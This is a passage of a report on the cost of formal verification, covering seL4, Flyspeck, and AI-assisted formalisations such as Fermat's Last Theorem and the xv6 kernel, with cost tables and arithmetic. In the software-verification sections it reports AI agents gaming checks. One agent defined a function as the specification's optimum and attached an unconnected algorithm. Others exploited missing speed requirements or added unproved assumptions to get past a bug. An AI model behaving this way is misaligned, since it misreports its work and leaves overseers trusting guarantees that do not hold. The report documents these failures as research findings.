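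Proof effort can grow almost linearly with size only if the interfaces between parts are much simpler than the parts themselves. The proof of each part must rely only on the specifications of the parts it interacts with, not on their internal data. Each part must also interact with only a few others, because if every part interacts with every other, the number of interfaces grows with the square of the number of parts. CompCert's separate passes come close to meeting these conditions, since each pass takes in a program in a well-defined language and outputs one for the next pass.

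Heiser thinks nobody could split seL4 in this way. He jokingly defines a microkernel as "the black gunk that's left when you pull all the easy bits out". In his view, systems that claim to be similar but more modular have given up some generality or performance. He doesn't expect anyone to verify a truly comparable kernel for much less soon.

### Lines of proof per line of code

Researchers often compare verification projects by dividing lines of proof by lines of code. Heiser calls this ratio meaningless and uses a sorting function to explain why. One team might prove that the function returns a list of the right length in ascending order, but a function that ignores its input and always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Another team might also prove that every number in the output occurs in the input, but a function that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 would still pass. A complete specification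 also requires each number to occur as often in the output as in the input. The code is the same in all three cases, but the proof gets longer as the specification improves, so the team with the most useful result has the worst ratio.

Heiser compares six systems, two of them unnamed. People wrote the proofs for seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM interactively, while the others used automatic solvers. The sizes below are in thousands of lines. The last column, calculated for this report, is proof size divided by the square of specification size.

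| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Anonymous, small | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Anonymous, larger | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

seL4 seems to need three times as much effort as SeKVM by the usual ratio, but the two are about equal after allowing for seL4's much larger specification. The automatic proofs of Ironclad and the larger anonymous system are shorter relative to their specifications, although Heiser argues that automatic methods can handle only fairly simple specifications. He suspects that the small anonymous system does badly because some of the effort doesn't shrink with size. The last column is no more reliable than the usual ratio for estimating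 effort, because it covers only six systems and they use several specification languages.

Heiser also corrects the usual figure of 200,000 lines of proof for seL4, which includes some that software generated. People wrote about 165,000 lines. The proof took 11 person-years, excluding work on its reusable tools, or about 3.5 person-weeks per 1,000 human-written lines (own arithmetic). This is in line with the project's rule of thumb.

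### Porting, new features and upkeep

The original seL4 proof covered one 32-bit Arm processor. seL4 now has proofs for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors, but porting them has taken substantial work. In *Would verifying ARM64 be any more difficult than verifying ARM32 was?*, Obenour (2020) asked the project's mailing list about 64-bit Arm. A developer replied that it should be no harder than the original 32-bit proof, because the team had learned a lot, had dealt with 64-bit arithmetic on other processors, and had made the proofs less dependent on any one design. But the part of the processor that controls memory and privileges was different enough to make this "essentially a new port". Much of the effort goes into virtual memory, which gives each program its own view of the machine's memory. The developer expected IBM's Power processors to take significantly more work because they organise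 virtual memory quite differently.

In a comment under *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), Heiser estimated that the correctness proof for 64-bit Arm, which was already under way, still needed "a few person-years" of highly specialist time. If "a few" means three, the remaining work alone equalled about a quarter of the 11 person-years spent on the original proof (own arithmetic). No measured total for a port seems to be public. Porting also takes effort without adding much code, so an estimate based on lines of code would miss most of that effort.

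There is equally little evidence on new features. Verifying the shortcut for fast messages took 5 person-months, one of the few measurements of the effort needed for a change to seL4. A larger change was a variant of the kernel that manages processor time so that critical and less critical programs can share a machine. Klein (2016) included its verification on a roadmap in the talk *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, which has the same title as the later paper. The developers finished the verification about ten years after the talk. That delay doesn't show how much labour it took, since seL4's verification work has sometimes had to wait for funding.

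According to Klein's talk, upkeep involves updating proofs when the code changes, rerunning them automatically, and simplifying and reorganising them. By 2016 the team had been doing this for seven years. One colleague summed it up as "Verification is fast, maintenance is forever." By the time of the later paper, the proofs had grown to more than 600,000 lines, but this growth includes new security results, so it can't be used to measure the effort spent on upkeep.

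Klein and colleagues deliberately left maintenance out of their statistical studies, so the upkeep term u in the cost formula for guaranteed-safe AI has no measured value even for the best-documented project. Upkeep could still be large. If it took 5% of the original proof effort each year (an invented rate), total upkeep would equal that effort after 20 years, a plausible service life for grid equipment.

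### Multiplying a cost per line

Excluding its tools, seL4 cost about $218 per line. At that rate, a system of 100,000 lines would cost $22 million, but if cost grew with the square of size, it would cost about $250 million (own arithmetic). The lower figure is reasonable for about a dozen separate programs of seL4's size with simple interfaces, and the higher one for a single program in which every part affects every other. A forecast based only on the number of lines can't distinguish between these cases.

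Shankar's forecast shows how uncertain such estimates are. He assumes that future projects will need 5 to 10 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 20 for seL4, and concludes that one person could verify 1,500 to 3,000 lines of code a year. A system of 100,000 lines would then take 33 to 67 person-years. But he trusts the underlying seL4 figures only to within a factor of ten, which widens the range to 3–670 person-years (own arithmetic).

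Productivity also changes with tools and experience. *Verification is Engineering* (Dodds, 2020) reports that over two years Galois, which verifies software for clients, went from about 400 verified lines with one engineer to about 20,000 with six. Lines per engineer rose about eightfold (own arithmetic), even though the later code included handwritten assembly and more complicated algorithms. According to *please measure verification burden*, a LessWrong post, managers at such organisations still rely on anecdotes and very wide margins of error.

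None of these studies can determine the cost of modelling a physical system, because they start from an existing specification and count the definitions in it. For the grid controller described earlier, widening the assumed range of evening demand from 40–60 megawatts to 30–70 would not change the size of the statement, even if it made the proof much harder. Collecting the measurements to justify either range would cost money but would not make the proof longer.

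The square law may not carry over to proofs about physical systems either. A few equations can describe a network of generators and batteries whose stability is very hard to prove. Splitting the grid into districts might help, if each district's proof could assume that the power crossing its boundary stays within a stated range. But stating a range doesn't limit the actual flow of power, so engineers would still have to show that the real network stays within those ranges.

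## What AI has done to the cost of formal mathematics

Every plan for guaranteed-safe AI assumes that AI will make proof cheap. These measurements cannot test that assumption, because people did most of the work behind them by hand. Formal mathematics is the cleanest test, because a proof assistant either accepts a proof or rejects it and because few other costs are involved. In the cost formula, m is zero because there is no physical system to model, and s is close to zero because mathematicians usually agree on what a famous theorem states. The remaining costs are the proof (p) and shared libraries and tools (part of F).

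### The human baseline

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998 with the help of long computer calculations. Hales recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that the twelve referees became exhausted and quit, and that full publication took nearly eight years. In 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to have a computer check every step of the proof.

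Hales expected the work to take about 20 "work-years", according to the University of Pittsburgh's *The Changing Nature of Proof*. The journal version of *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* gives 10 August 2014 as the completion date, more than eleven and a half years after the project was announced. If Hales's forecast was right, the paper's 22 authors averaged about 11 months each (own arithmetic). The forecast may have been too low, since the project led directly to five doctoral theses, which alone would account for 15 person-years at three years each.

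Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture took more than translating the existing proof. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes how Hales wrote a new version, called a blueprint, with more precise statements, shorter lemmas and chapters that different people could formalise independently. An 84-page appendix supplied further detail. The team corrected hundreds of small errors, and much of the geometry in their proof assistant's library exists because it was needed for the project, Flyspeck. According to a message announcing the result, signed only "Mark", the proof is hundreds of thousands of lines long.

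Hales and colleagues consider Flyspeck similar in size and complexity to seL4, CompCert and the formal proof of the odd order theorem, a central result about finite groups. A team led by Georges Gonthier took six years to complete the odd order proof. Gonthier had earlier written the 60,000-line proof of the four colour theorem that the seL4 group compares with its own. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which volunteers checked a recent theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze, took about a year and a half. Neither duration is in person-years.

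### AI-assisted formalisations of known theorems

The next table lists work from late 2025 and 2026 that used AI to turn published proofs written for people into proofs that a computer could check. Most of the figures come from the people who did the work or built the AI system.

| Work | What people supplied | Elapsed time | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | Scaffolding, and review of key lemmas | A few weeks | 25,000 |
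| Sphere packing in 8 dimensions, final stage | A blueprint and almost two years of work | 5 days | About 70,000 in total |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | The published paper | 2 weeks | About 120,000 |
| Topology textbook, first version | The book, and a feedback loop with a proof checker | About 6 weeks | 160,000, unfinished |
| Topology textbook in Isabelle | The book, and about 17% of the interaction | 24 active days | 85,472 |
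| Fermat's Last Theorem | A one-line statement, earlier Lean files and occasional priorities | 11 days | 13 million |

Math, Inc., a start-up, used its AI system Gauss to formalise the strong prime number theorem in Lean. The prime number theorem describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, and the strong version gives a tighter bound on the error. The company estimates that Gauss did in weeks what would otherwise have taken months or years. One Lean user replied, "Those are some monster proof bodies," when Poiroux (2025) invited comments in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*.

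A separate human project formalised the prime number theorem. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), software engineers volunteered a few hours at weekends, and a workshop finished the remaining goals in five eight-hour days. The two projects' times do not give a meaningful speed-up, because nobody totalled the weekend hours and the projects proved different versions of the theorem.

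Sphere packing allows a better comparison. Maryna Viazovska found the densest packing in eight dimensions in 2016, and she and Sidharth Hariharan began to formalise her proof in March 2024. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss completed the final stages in February 2026. The team had expected to need six more months with existing tools, according to Math, Inc. (2026). EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* puts Gauss's time at five days. Both figures are for the same task, so they can be compared directly, and the ratio is about 36 (own arithmetic).

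That ratio compares a forecast with a reported time, and it measures calendar time, not money. The work may also have started earlier than the reported time implies. In the Lean community's account of the project, Gauss had already filled 30 gaps, including an integral that the team had struggled with for months. Math, Inc. then stopped communicating, and the team waited more than two months to learn why. If Gauss was working on the proof throughout that period, the speed-up was at most threefold. The computing bill would show whether the work also became cheaper.

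For the 24-dimensional proof, a member of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that "we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else". This is good evidence that Gauss no longer needed a human blueprint, and writing one had been a large part of the work on Flyspeck. But Gauss could presumably reuse the mathematics from the eight-dimensional project, so starting from scratch would probably have taken longer than two weeks.

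### A textbook for $100

*130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes using a language model to formalize James Munkres's textbook on general topology, the abstract study of shape and continuity. Josef Urban connected the model to a fast proof checker with a small foundational library, and let the model revise its work until the checker accepted it. The model produced 130,000 of its 160,000 lines in two weeks, for about $100 in subscription fees. That is less than a tenth of a cent per line (own arithmetic), but the fee excludes Urban's time and may not cover the provider's computing costs.

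A team including Urban then formalized the whole book in Isabelle, which has a large library and a built-in tool for finding short proofs. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports 806 results proved without gaps. The model and its tools carried out about 83% of the interaction without help. People intervened mainly to correct recurring problems, such as the model choosing only easy goals.

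The complete Isabelle version is little more than half as long as Urban's unfinished one, so a price per line would be misleading here too. Neither version can be used to estimate AI's speed-up over people, because no comparable human team has reported how long it took to formalise the same book.

A textbook also needs more checking than a single theorem, because somebody has to compare the definitions and all 806 results with the book.

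### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a multi-year community project to formalise it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of its model Claude, working in parallel, produced a complete Lean proof in August 2026.

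The proof used about six billion output tokens (the units of text a language model generates). Anthropic has not given a price, but at an assumed $25 to $50 per million tokens, the output would cost $150,000 to $300,000 (own arithmetic), roughly the cost of employing a researcher for a year or so. This estimate excludes the cost of the text the model read, staff, and any failed attempts not included in the token total.

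Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. But the agents built on Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other, and followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument. Other agents usually checked each intermediate statement before any attempt to prove it, which caught several false ones. Two independent programs checked the finished proof, and one of them confirmed that its final statement matched the version in Mathlib.

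Shared tools made a large difference. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built by Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. It keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which others, stores statements separately from proofs, and lets agents search for earlier results in plain language. ARIA's planned store for models and proofs has a similar purpose, so the agents' success with Prove2Me supports ARIA's decision to spend more on tools. Because Peng's group had already built the platform, the 11 days exclude part of F.

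The agents were poor at predicting how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish an important theorem by Barry Mazur. They finished it that evening, so the plan had overestimated the remaining time by a factor of ten or more.

This proof's length is a misleading measure of the human labour needed to prove the same result, because people would have written a far shorter proof. The seL4 rule of thumb of three to four weeks per 1,000 lines would give 750 to 1,000 person-years for its 13 million lines (own arithmetic). Comparing the 11 days with the years Buzzard's project was expected to take is not much better, since his team had not finished and Claude used some of its work.

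A proof's length could still affect how hard it is to maintain. This proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, and Anthropic acknowledges that it would not be accepted into Mathlib in its present form. But Buzzard told Anthropic that such proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon". Engineers might not need to maintain a long proof for a grid controller if an AI system could cheaply write a new one each time the grid changed. Whether this would cost less than maintaining the old proof depends on how often the grid changes and how much of the old proof remains usable.

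Anthropic's researchers took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem on a much smaller budget of three consumer subscriptions. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. This was again the developer's own experiment, but others should be able to repeat it easily because it used ordinary subscriptions.

### Benchmarks and open problems

In her 2026 thesis for ARIA, Ammann cites a rise in AI scores from 26% to 63% on miniF2F, a set of competition-level problems for proof assistants. Those scores are now out of date, and newer benchmarks use much harder problems. One is the Lean AI formalization leaderboard, where a system called Axiom Prover ranked first in September 2026 with 264 problems solved. The leaderboard's problems usually have known solutions and need at most a page or so of additional setup beyond Mathlib. Epoch AI, a research organisation,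 goes further by using a set of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Benchmark results leave out the cost of building a library or stating a new problem. OpenAI's releases are better evidence of the cost of solving problems whose answers nobody knows in advance. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find solutions to ten open problems at roughly $2,000, or $200 each (own arithmetic). People then prepared the manuscripts with the model, which afterwards wrote a Lean proof of each result. OpenAI does not say that the $2,000 covers these later steps, so the figure can't be taken as the cost of ten verified proofs.

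On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If each family solved one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. If failures also took as long as successes, the model used about 32 hours of computing per success, including failed attempts (own arithmetic). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked for the list of failures, which OpenAI has not published.

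Many of the manuscripts also lack formal proofs. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, which a computer can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error in one that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised another fourteen. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the unformalised ones. Human experts have to check those, and the three hours of computing do not include their time.

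The cost of solving an open problem also varies widely. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. That effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars in computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. At $2 million, it would have cost 10,000 times as much as one of the ten results from August (own arithmetic). An average price per theorem would therefore be little help in budgeting for a particular one.

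### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

OpenAI published a Lean proof with its Navier–Stokes paper, but the two do not match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that some intermediate results are weaker in Lean than in the paper. In one case, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of its input, while the Lean version needs five. In another, the paper and the Lean proof use different arguments to prove different bounds.

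Bastounis and colleagues use a school-level example to show how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave an AI model a false proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, so the result did not support the argument they had supplied.

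They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. For guaranteed-safe AI, a second valid proof would be harmless, because operators rely on the certificate, not the prose. A mismatch in the statement or definitions would be much more serious. If a grid controller's auditors read an English summary that overstates the formal theorem, the checker will accept the proof and the auditors will approve a guarantee that the proof does not establish.

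Flyspeck's team treated checking the theorem's statement as a separate job from checking its proof. Hales and colleagues write that auditors must examine the definitions to see whether the right theorem was formalised, and they included a supplementary theorem to show that basic terms such as distance and square root had their usual meanings. They thought their greatest vulnerability was one statement that people had translated by hand between two proof assistants. This audit was small compared with the original review because the rest of the proof needed no expert referee. AI can make the proof far longer without making such an audit much longer, if the final statement and its definitions stay short.

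### Choosing the theorem

The cost of proving a known theorem is little help in estimating the cost of choosing the right one. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem for centuries, but the engineers of the district grid controller would have to write their own theorem. An AI system could prove it just as cheaply if it covered the wrong range of demand.

The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem also had a published proof to follow, so the theorem was known to be true. Engineers designing a new controller have no such proof, and their safety claim may be false, in which case no search will find a proof. A long failed search does not show whether the controller is unsafe or the theorem is merely hard to prove. The engineers may then have to change the controller, narrow the claim or improve the model, and start again. The 11-day run is therefore a better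 guide to the cost of formalising a proof that engineers already understand than to the cost of certifying a new design.

OpenAI's October release also shows that a large supply of theorems can contain few useful ones. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and thought seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a Lean proof. His sample is small and relevance is a matter of judgement, but judging it still took an expert's time.

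## What AI has done to the cost of software verification

Software verification falls between formal mathematics and certifying a power grid, because it needs almost no world model but somebody still has to write the specification. Researchers have tested AI on this work by running benchmarks, which supply the specifications and count the proofs, and by building whole verified components with AI agents. The benchmarks give clear success rates on fairly small tasks. The components provide better evidence about cost, but nearly all of their figures come from the people who built them.

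### Benchmarks with supplied specifications

Success rates depend heavily on the language. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does most of the proving and the programmer adds annotations where it gets stuck. In Lean, the programmer writes a script that guides the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms in all three languages, calls the obstacle a "syntax barrier" in Dafny and Verus and a "search barrier" in Lean.

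*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gives results for nine models. In one test, they had to make 782 existing Dafny programs pass the verifier. The best model succeeded on 89% of the programs, and the models together succeeded on 97%. Models did worse when they also had to write the code. GPT-5 solved 76% of 157 small tasks in Dafny but 31% of them in Verus, and it solved 38% of 4,006 programming puzzles in Lean.

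seL4's proofs are a tougher test, because each theorem depends on a large body of earlier definitions and results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model on explanations of seL4's existing proof steps, leaving out the theorems reserved for the test. It proved 52% of 660 theorems. The best earlier result was 27%, achieved with GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the two figures don't measure progress exactly. The model also received relevant lemmas and definitions along with each theorem, and finding the right lemmas was a large part of the original work.

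Two other projects show why seL4 is difficult for general-purpose models. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example of two reasoning models that recognised a theorem from seL4 but misused a proof command specific to seL4. *PROMISE* (2026) uses 223 seL4 theorems and counts a proof only if the whole file containing it still builds, as an engineer maintaining the kernel would need.

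Specialised provers may no longer be necessary, however. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, outperformed systems designed for proof. The agent had to prove whole lemmas about concurrent programs, and a single lemma of this kind can take an expert hours or days.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark closest to real projects, adapts 43 software repositories into Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total. In the main test, an agent has 90 minutes to write the code and prove every specification. GPT-5.5, at the highest reasoning setting tested, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. Every agent failed on the same ten projects, even when Ye and colleagues supplied the code.

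| Test | What the AI had to supply | Size | Best single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Whatever existing Dafny code needed to pass the verifier | 782 programs | 89% |
| Verina, in Dafny | Code and proof | 157 tasks | 76% |
| Verina, in Verus | Code and proof | 157 tasks | 31% |
| FVAPPS, in Lean | Code and proof | 4,006 tasks | 38% |
| seL4 theorems, in Isabelle | Proof, with relevant lemmas given | 660 theorems | 52% |
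| Vero, by specification | Code and proof in Lean | 2,705 specifications | 87% |
| Vero, by project | Code and proof of every specification | 43 projects | 63% |

GPT-5.5 cost $106 per completed Vero project, including the money spent on projects it failed to complete. At its default setting, the same model cost a third as much in total but $464 per completed project, because it completed only two. These figures are approximate because Ye and colleagues had to estimate the cost of runs that hit the time limit, which were about two-thirds of the total. The projects are also small for repositories. GPT-5.5's median submission had about 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof.

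### Weak specifications

A proof can pass a benchmark even if it has little to do with the program that runs. In one Vero project, an agent had to write a function that finds the lowest-weight path through a network. It defined the function as whatever answer the specification defined as optimal, which made the proof trivial, and then attached a real algorithm for the computer to run, with nothing connecting the proof to that algorithm. The algorithm's output matched the reference program's on all 20,440 test networks, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the trick.

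Ye and colleagues changed their grader to reject this and several other ways of cheating. Cheating accounted for 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed, so without these checks its success rate would have looked about two percentage points higher (own arithmetic).

Agents can also follow the rules but exploit what a specification omits. Another Vero project assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The original code uses a fast method that is hard to reason about. Three agents replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment, about 2.4 billion billion for 20 workers. The program satisfies every specification because none sets a speed requirement. At least 3 of the 39 projects that agents completed in this mode (8%) were therefore useless in practice (own arithmetic). A grid controller that took an hour to choose its next action could pass a safety proof in the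 same way.

Ye and colleagues reviewed their specifications by hand, but AI agents that tried to disprove them found 38 faulty ones, about 1.4% of the total. Most of the faults came from a mistranslated definition or a missing condition, such as a requirement that two inputs have the same length. The first attempt to repair four of them was also wrong. This method detects only specifications that are false or contradictory, so it will miss one that is true but too weak.

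Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that validating specifications is now the main bottleneck. He defines intent formalisation as translating what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check, from a handful of tests to a full mathematical description. He judges a specification by whether it is sound, meaning it accepts all correct behaviour, and complete, meaning it rejects incorrect behaviour. A tool can estimate both by taking examples of correct inputs and outputs, checking that the specification accepts them, then altering the outputs and counting how often the specification rejects the altered versions.

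One of his examples is a function that finds the elements common to two lists. An AI-written specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and allowed no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, because it didn't require the result to include all the common elements. An automatic completeness check found the flaw.

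Such checks depend on the quality of their examples, and Lahiri accepts that only the user can decide whether a specification is right. Tools can make that decision easier. TiCoder, for example, finds inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is correct. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-generated code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The tasks were small, and each developer could tell from a short example what the answer should be. Users of a large system may find its requirements much harder to judge one example at a time.

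### Components built by AI agents

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote under Philipp's supervision at the German company secunet. The software includes encryption, secure networking and a messaging client, and is written in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification. People wrote 1,800 of its 77,700 lines of code. An automatic prover proved 49,280 proof obligations, the individual statements that verification requires. Philipp gave the agents strategic advice but wrote no code or proofs for them.

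Three of the modules took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 of AI usage in total. For one of them, a key-exchange scheme called FrodoKEM, Philipp compares about 6 hours of supervision with the six weeks a junior developer needed for similar work. He reduces the resulting 40-fold time saving to 20-fold to allow for review and the time spent on instructions for the agents. He calls the comparison illustrative only, and it rests on a single developer.

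For most of the collection, the proofs establish only that the software never crashes through errors such as overflow or reading outside an array. They establish functional correctness for a few simpler parts. The agent's FrodoKEM code passed every proof even though it encoded messages correctly only for the smallest key size. Its SSH code, which sets up secure connections between computers, also passed, although it mixed two fields in the wrong order when deriving a key. Philipp discovered that mistake only when the program failed to communicate with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. These outside tests, which found faults that the prover could not, are the closest thing in the study to independent review.

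*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes a more ambitious claim. In it, one person reports directing AI agents on evenings and weekends for five weeks to build a stack running from an application down to a chip design submitted for manufacture, with different levels of verification for different layers. The paper argues that verification has become essential to working at the speed AI allows, but that AI has not by itself reduced the cost of trusting a design.

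The best-documented project is the verification of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports 102 days of work on it with Claude Code. The proof for the kernel's 6,657 lines of C and assembly has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Agents wrote nearly 1.3 million of those lines, and other tools generated the rest.

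The proof starts from the compiled kernel and a detailed model of a RISC-V computer with eight cores. Kaashoek and Zeldovich use concurrent separation logic to avoid considering every order in which the cores and devices might act. Each part of the proof owns certain memory or hardware, and no other part can change it without first obtaining ownership. This lets the agents reason about one function on one core at a time.

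The final theorem covers the kernel and seven programs that run on it. For example, if a user enters a command to print "hello world", the machine can print only those words or one of a list of permitted errors. The theorem rules out wrong output, but it does not guarantee that the machine will print anything. It also covers files that must survive a power cut.

ARIA's cybersecurity projects, with their Red Team, could provide more independent evidence once the first sprints finish.

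### Comparing xv6 with seL4

Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, or $0.45 per line of kernel code. At face value this is over 700 times cheaper than seL4, but the figure leaves out their own time, rented computers and any difference between the subscription price and the normal price of the AI usage.

They report 6,058 prompts but no working hours. If both worked full-time for the 102 days, they spent 0.56 person-years, or about 10 minutes per prompt. At the $139,000 per person-year implied by seL4's figures, their labour would have cost $78,000.

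The subscriptions probably cost less than paying by the token would have. The agents used 235 million output tokens and 174 billion input tokens, and nearly all the input was stored text that they reread. At assumed prices per million tokens of $25 for output, $5 for new input and $0.50 for stored input, this would cost about $104,000. The table compares the results with seL4's specifications, proofs and tools. It excludes the design and coding of seL4 because xv6 already existed. The calculations throughout are this report's own.

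| What the figure includes | Total | Per line of kernel code |
|---|---|---|
| xv6: subscriptions only | Under $3,000 | Under $0.45 |
| xv6: subscriptions and labour | $81,000 | $12 |
| xv6: tokens at assumed prices and labour | $182,000 | $27 |
| seL4: specifications, proof and tools | $2.8 million | $327 |

By these figures, xv6 was 12 to 27 times cheaper per line to verify. The gap would narrow if the figures included the cost of rented computers and of the roughly 9% of AI sessions whose usage records have been lost.

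In several respects, xv6 was the harder kernel to verify. It runs on many cores at once, allows interrupts while the kernel is working, and contains a complete file system. Its disk controller can write to memory while the processor does other work. seL4's designers avoided or excluded most of these difficulties. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also verified an existing program and changed little apart from fixing bugs. Their proof covers the compiled code directly, while the seL4 team needed another two person-years to cover theirs.

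The seL4 proof is stronger in other ways. It shows that every call to the kernel eventually returns, and the team later proved that one program cannot read another's secrets. The xv6 proof covers neither property, and it assumes that the processor orders memory operations more strictly than the RISC-V standard requires. seL4 is also a fast kernel in practical use, whereas xv6 was written to be easy for students to understand.

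The two teams also started with different resources. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a ready-made model of the processor and Iris, an established framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. They had also spent years verifying file systems, including FSCQ. Excluding the seL4 team's 9 person-years of work on tools and libraries lowers seL4's cost to $183 per line and xv6's cost advantage to a factor of 7 to 15 (own arithmetic). This adjustment favors seL4 too much, because the 102 days spent on xv6 also included building a new framework.

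### Where human time goes

When proofs take less labour, everything else makes up a larger share of the total. Specifications accounted for about 3% of the labour on seL4. If AI had cut all the other labour by a factor of 30, they would have accounted for 44% (own arithmetic).

On the xv6 kernel, people spent much of their effort deciding how to describe the system. The agents first specified the file system in terms of individual disk blocks, but these specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them describe files and directories instead, and the agents could then complete the proofs. The same problem arose with memory, interrupts and many other parts of the kernel. Agents were also poor at deciding which part of a concurrent program should own which data, although they could usually complete the proof once somebody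 had decided.

Agents given a badly framed task could spend days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal. The two researchers eventually discarded the work and started again with a more precise request. Three of the hardest problems each took three attempts. Having other agents criticise a design before anyone tried to prove it helped a great deal. One agent had been stuck for about two days, but after roughly ten rounds of review over a few hours, it finished the proof in about two hours.

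People also had to watch for proofs of the wrong thing. Near the end of the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to file away the plans for completed work, and it replied that one part was unfinished. The theorem about surviving a power cut assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it was useless to anyone who needed files to persist across restarts. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. Another time, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get around a bug it had failed to notice. Philipp's agents similarly told the prover to assume facts that it could not establish.

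To understand what the final theorem states, a reviewer has to examine only about 4,600 lines of definitions and the standard model of the processor, which adds another 21,000 lines. The agents' work in the other 98% of the development (own arithmetic) can be messy, provided that Rocq accepts it.

Checking the unproved assumptions is a separate job. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 tests to compare their model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor design, and found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but one affected the proof, which was valid only for a disk that processed requests in order. The emulator sometimes reordered them, and correcting the disk model meant revising part of the proof. These tests cost little because people can run a computer thousands of times in any state they choose.

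The project's most encouraging result was how little time the agents spent repairing the proof when the kernel changed. Changing one line of the kernel can move instructions throughout the compiled program and break proofs that refer to their addresses. The team updated the proof 26 times to match new versions of xv6. Among the 25 updates with surviving records, the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours. Together, these 25 updates took 1.8% of the agents' time on the project.

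This is a rare measurement of the upkeep term u. But the changes were mostly small bug fixes over about three months, so they are a poor guide to large new features or a 20-year service life. Strengthening an existing specification was slower than these routine updates, because other proofs relied on the old version and each attempt took around an hour.

### Have only the easy proofs become cheap?

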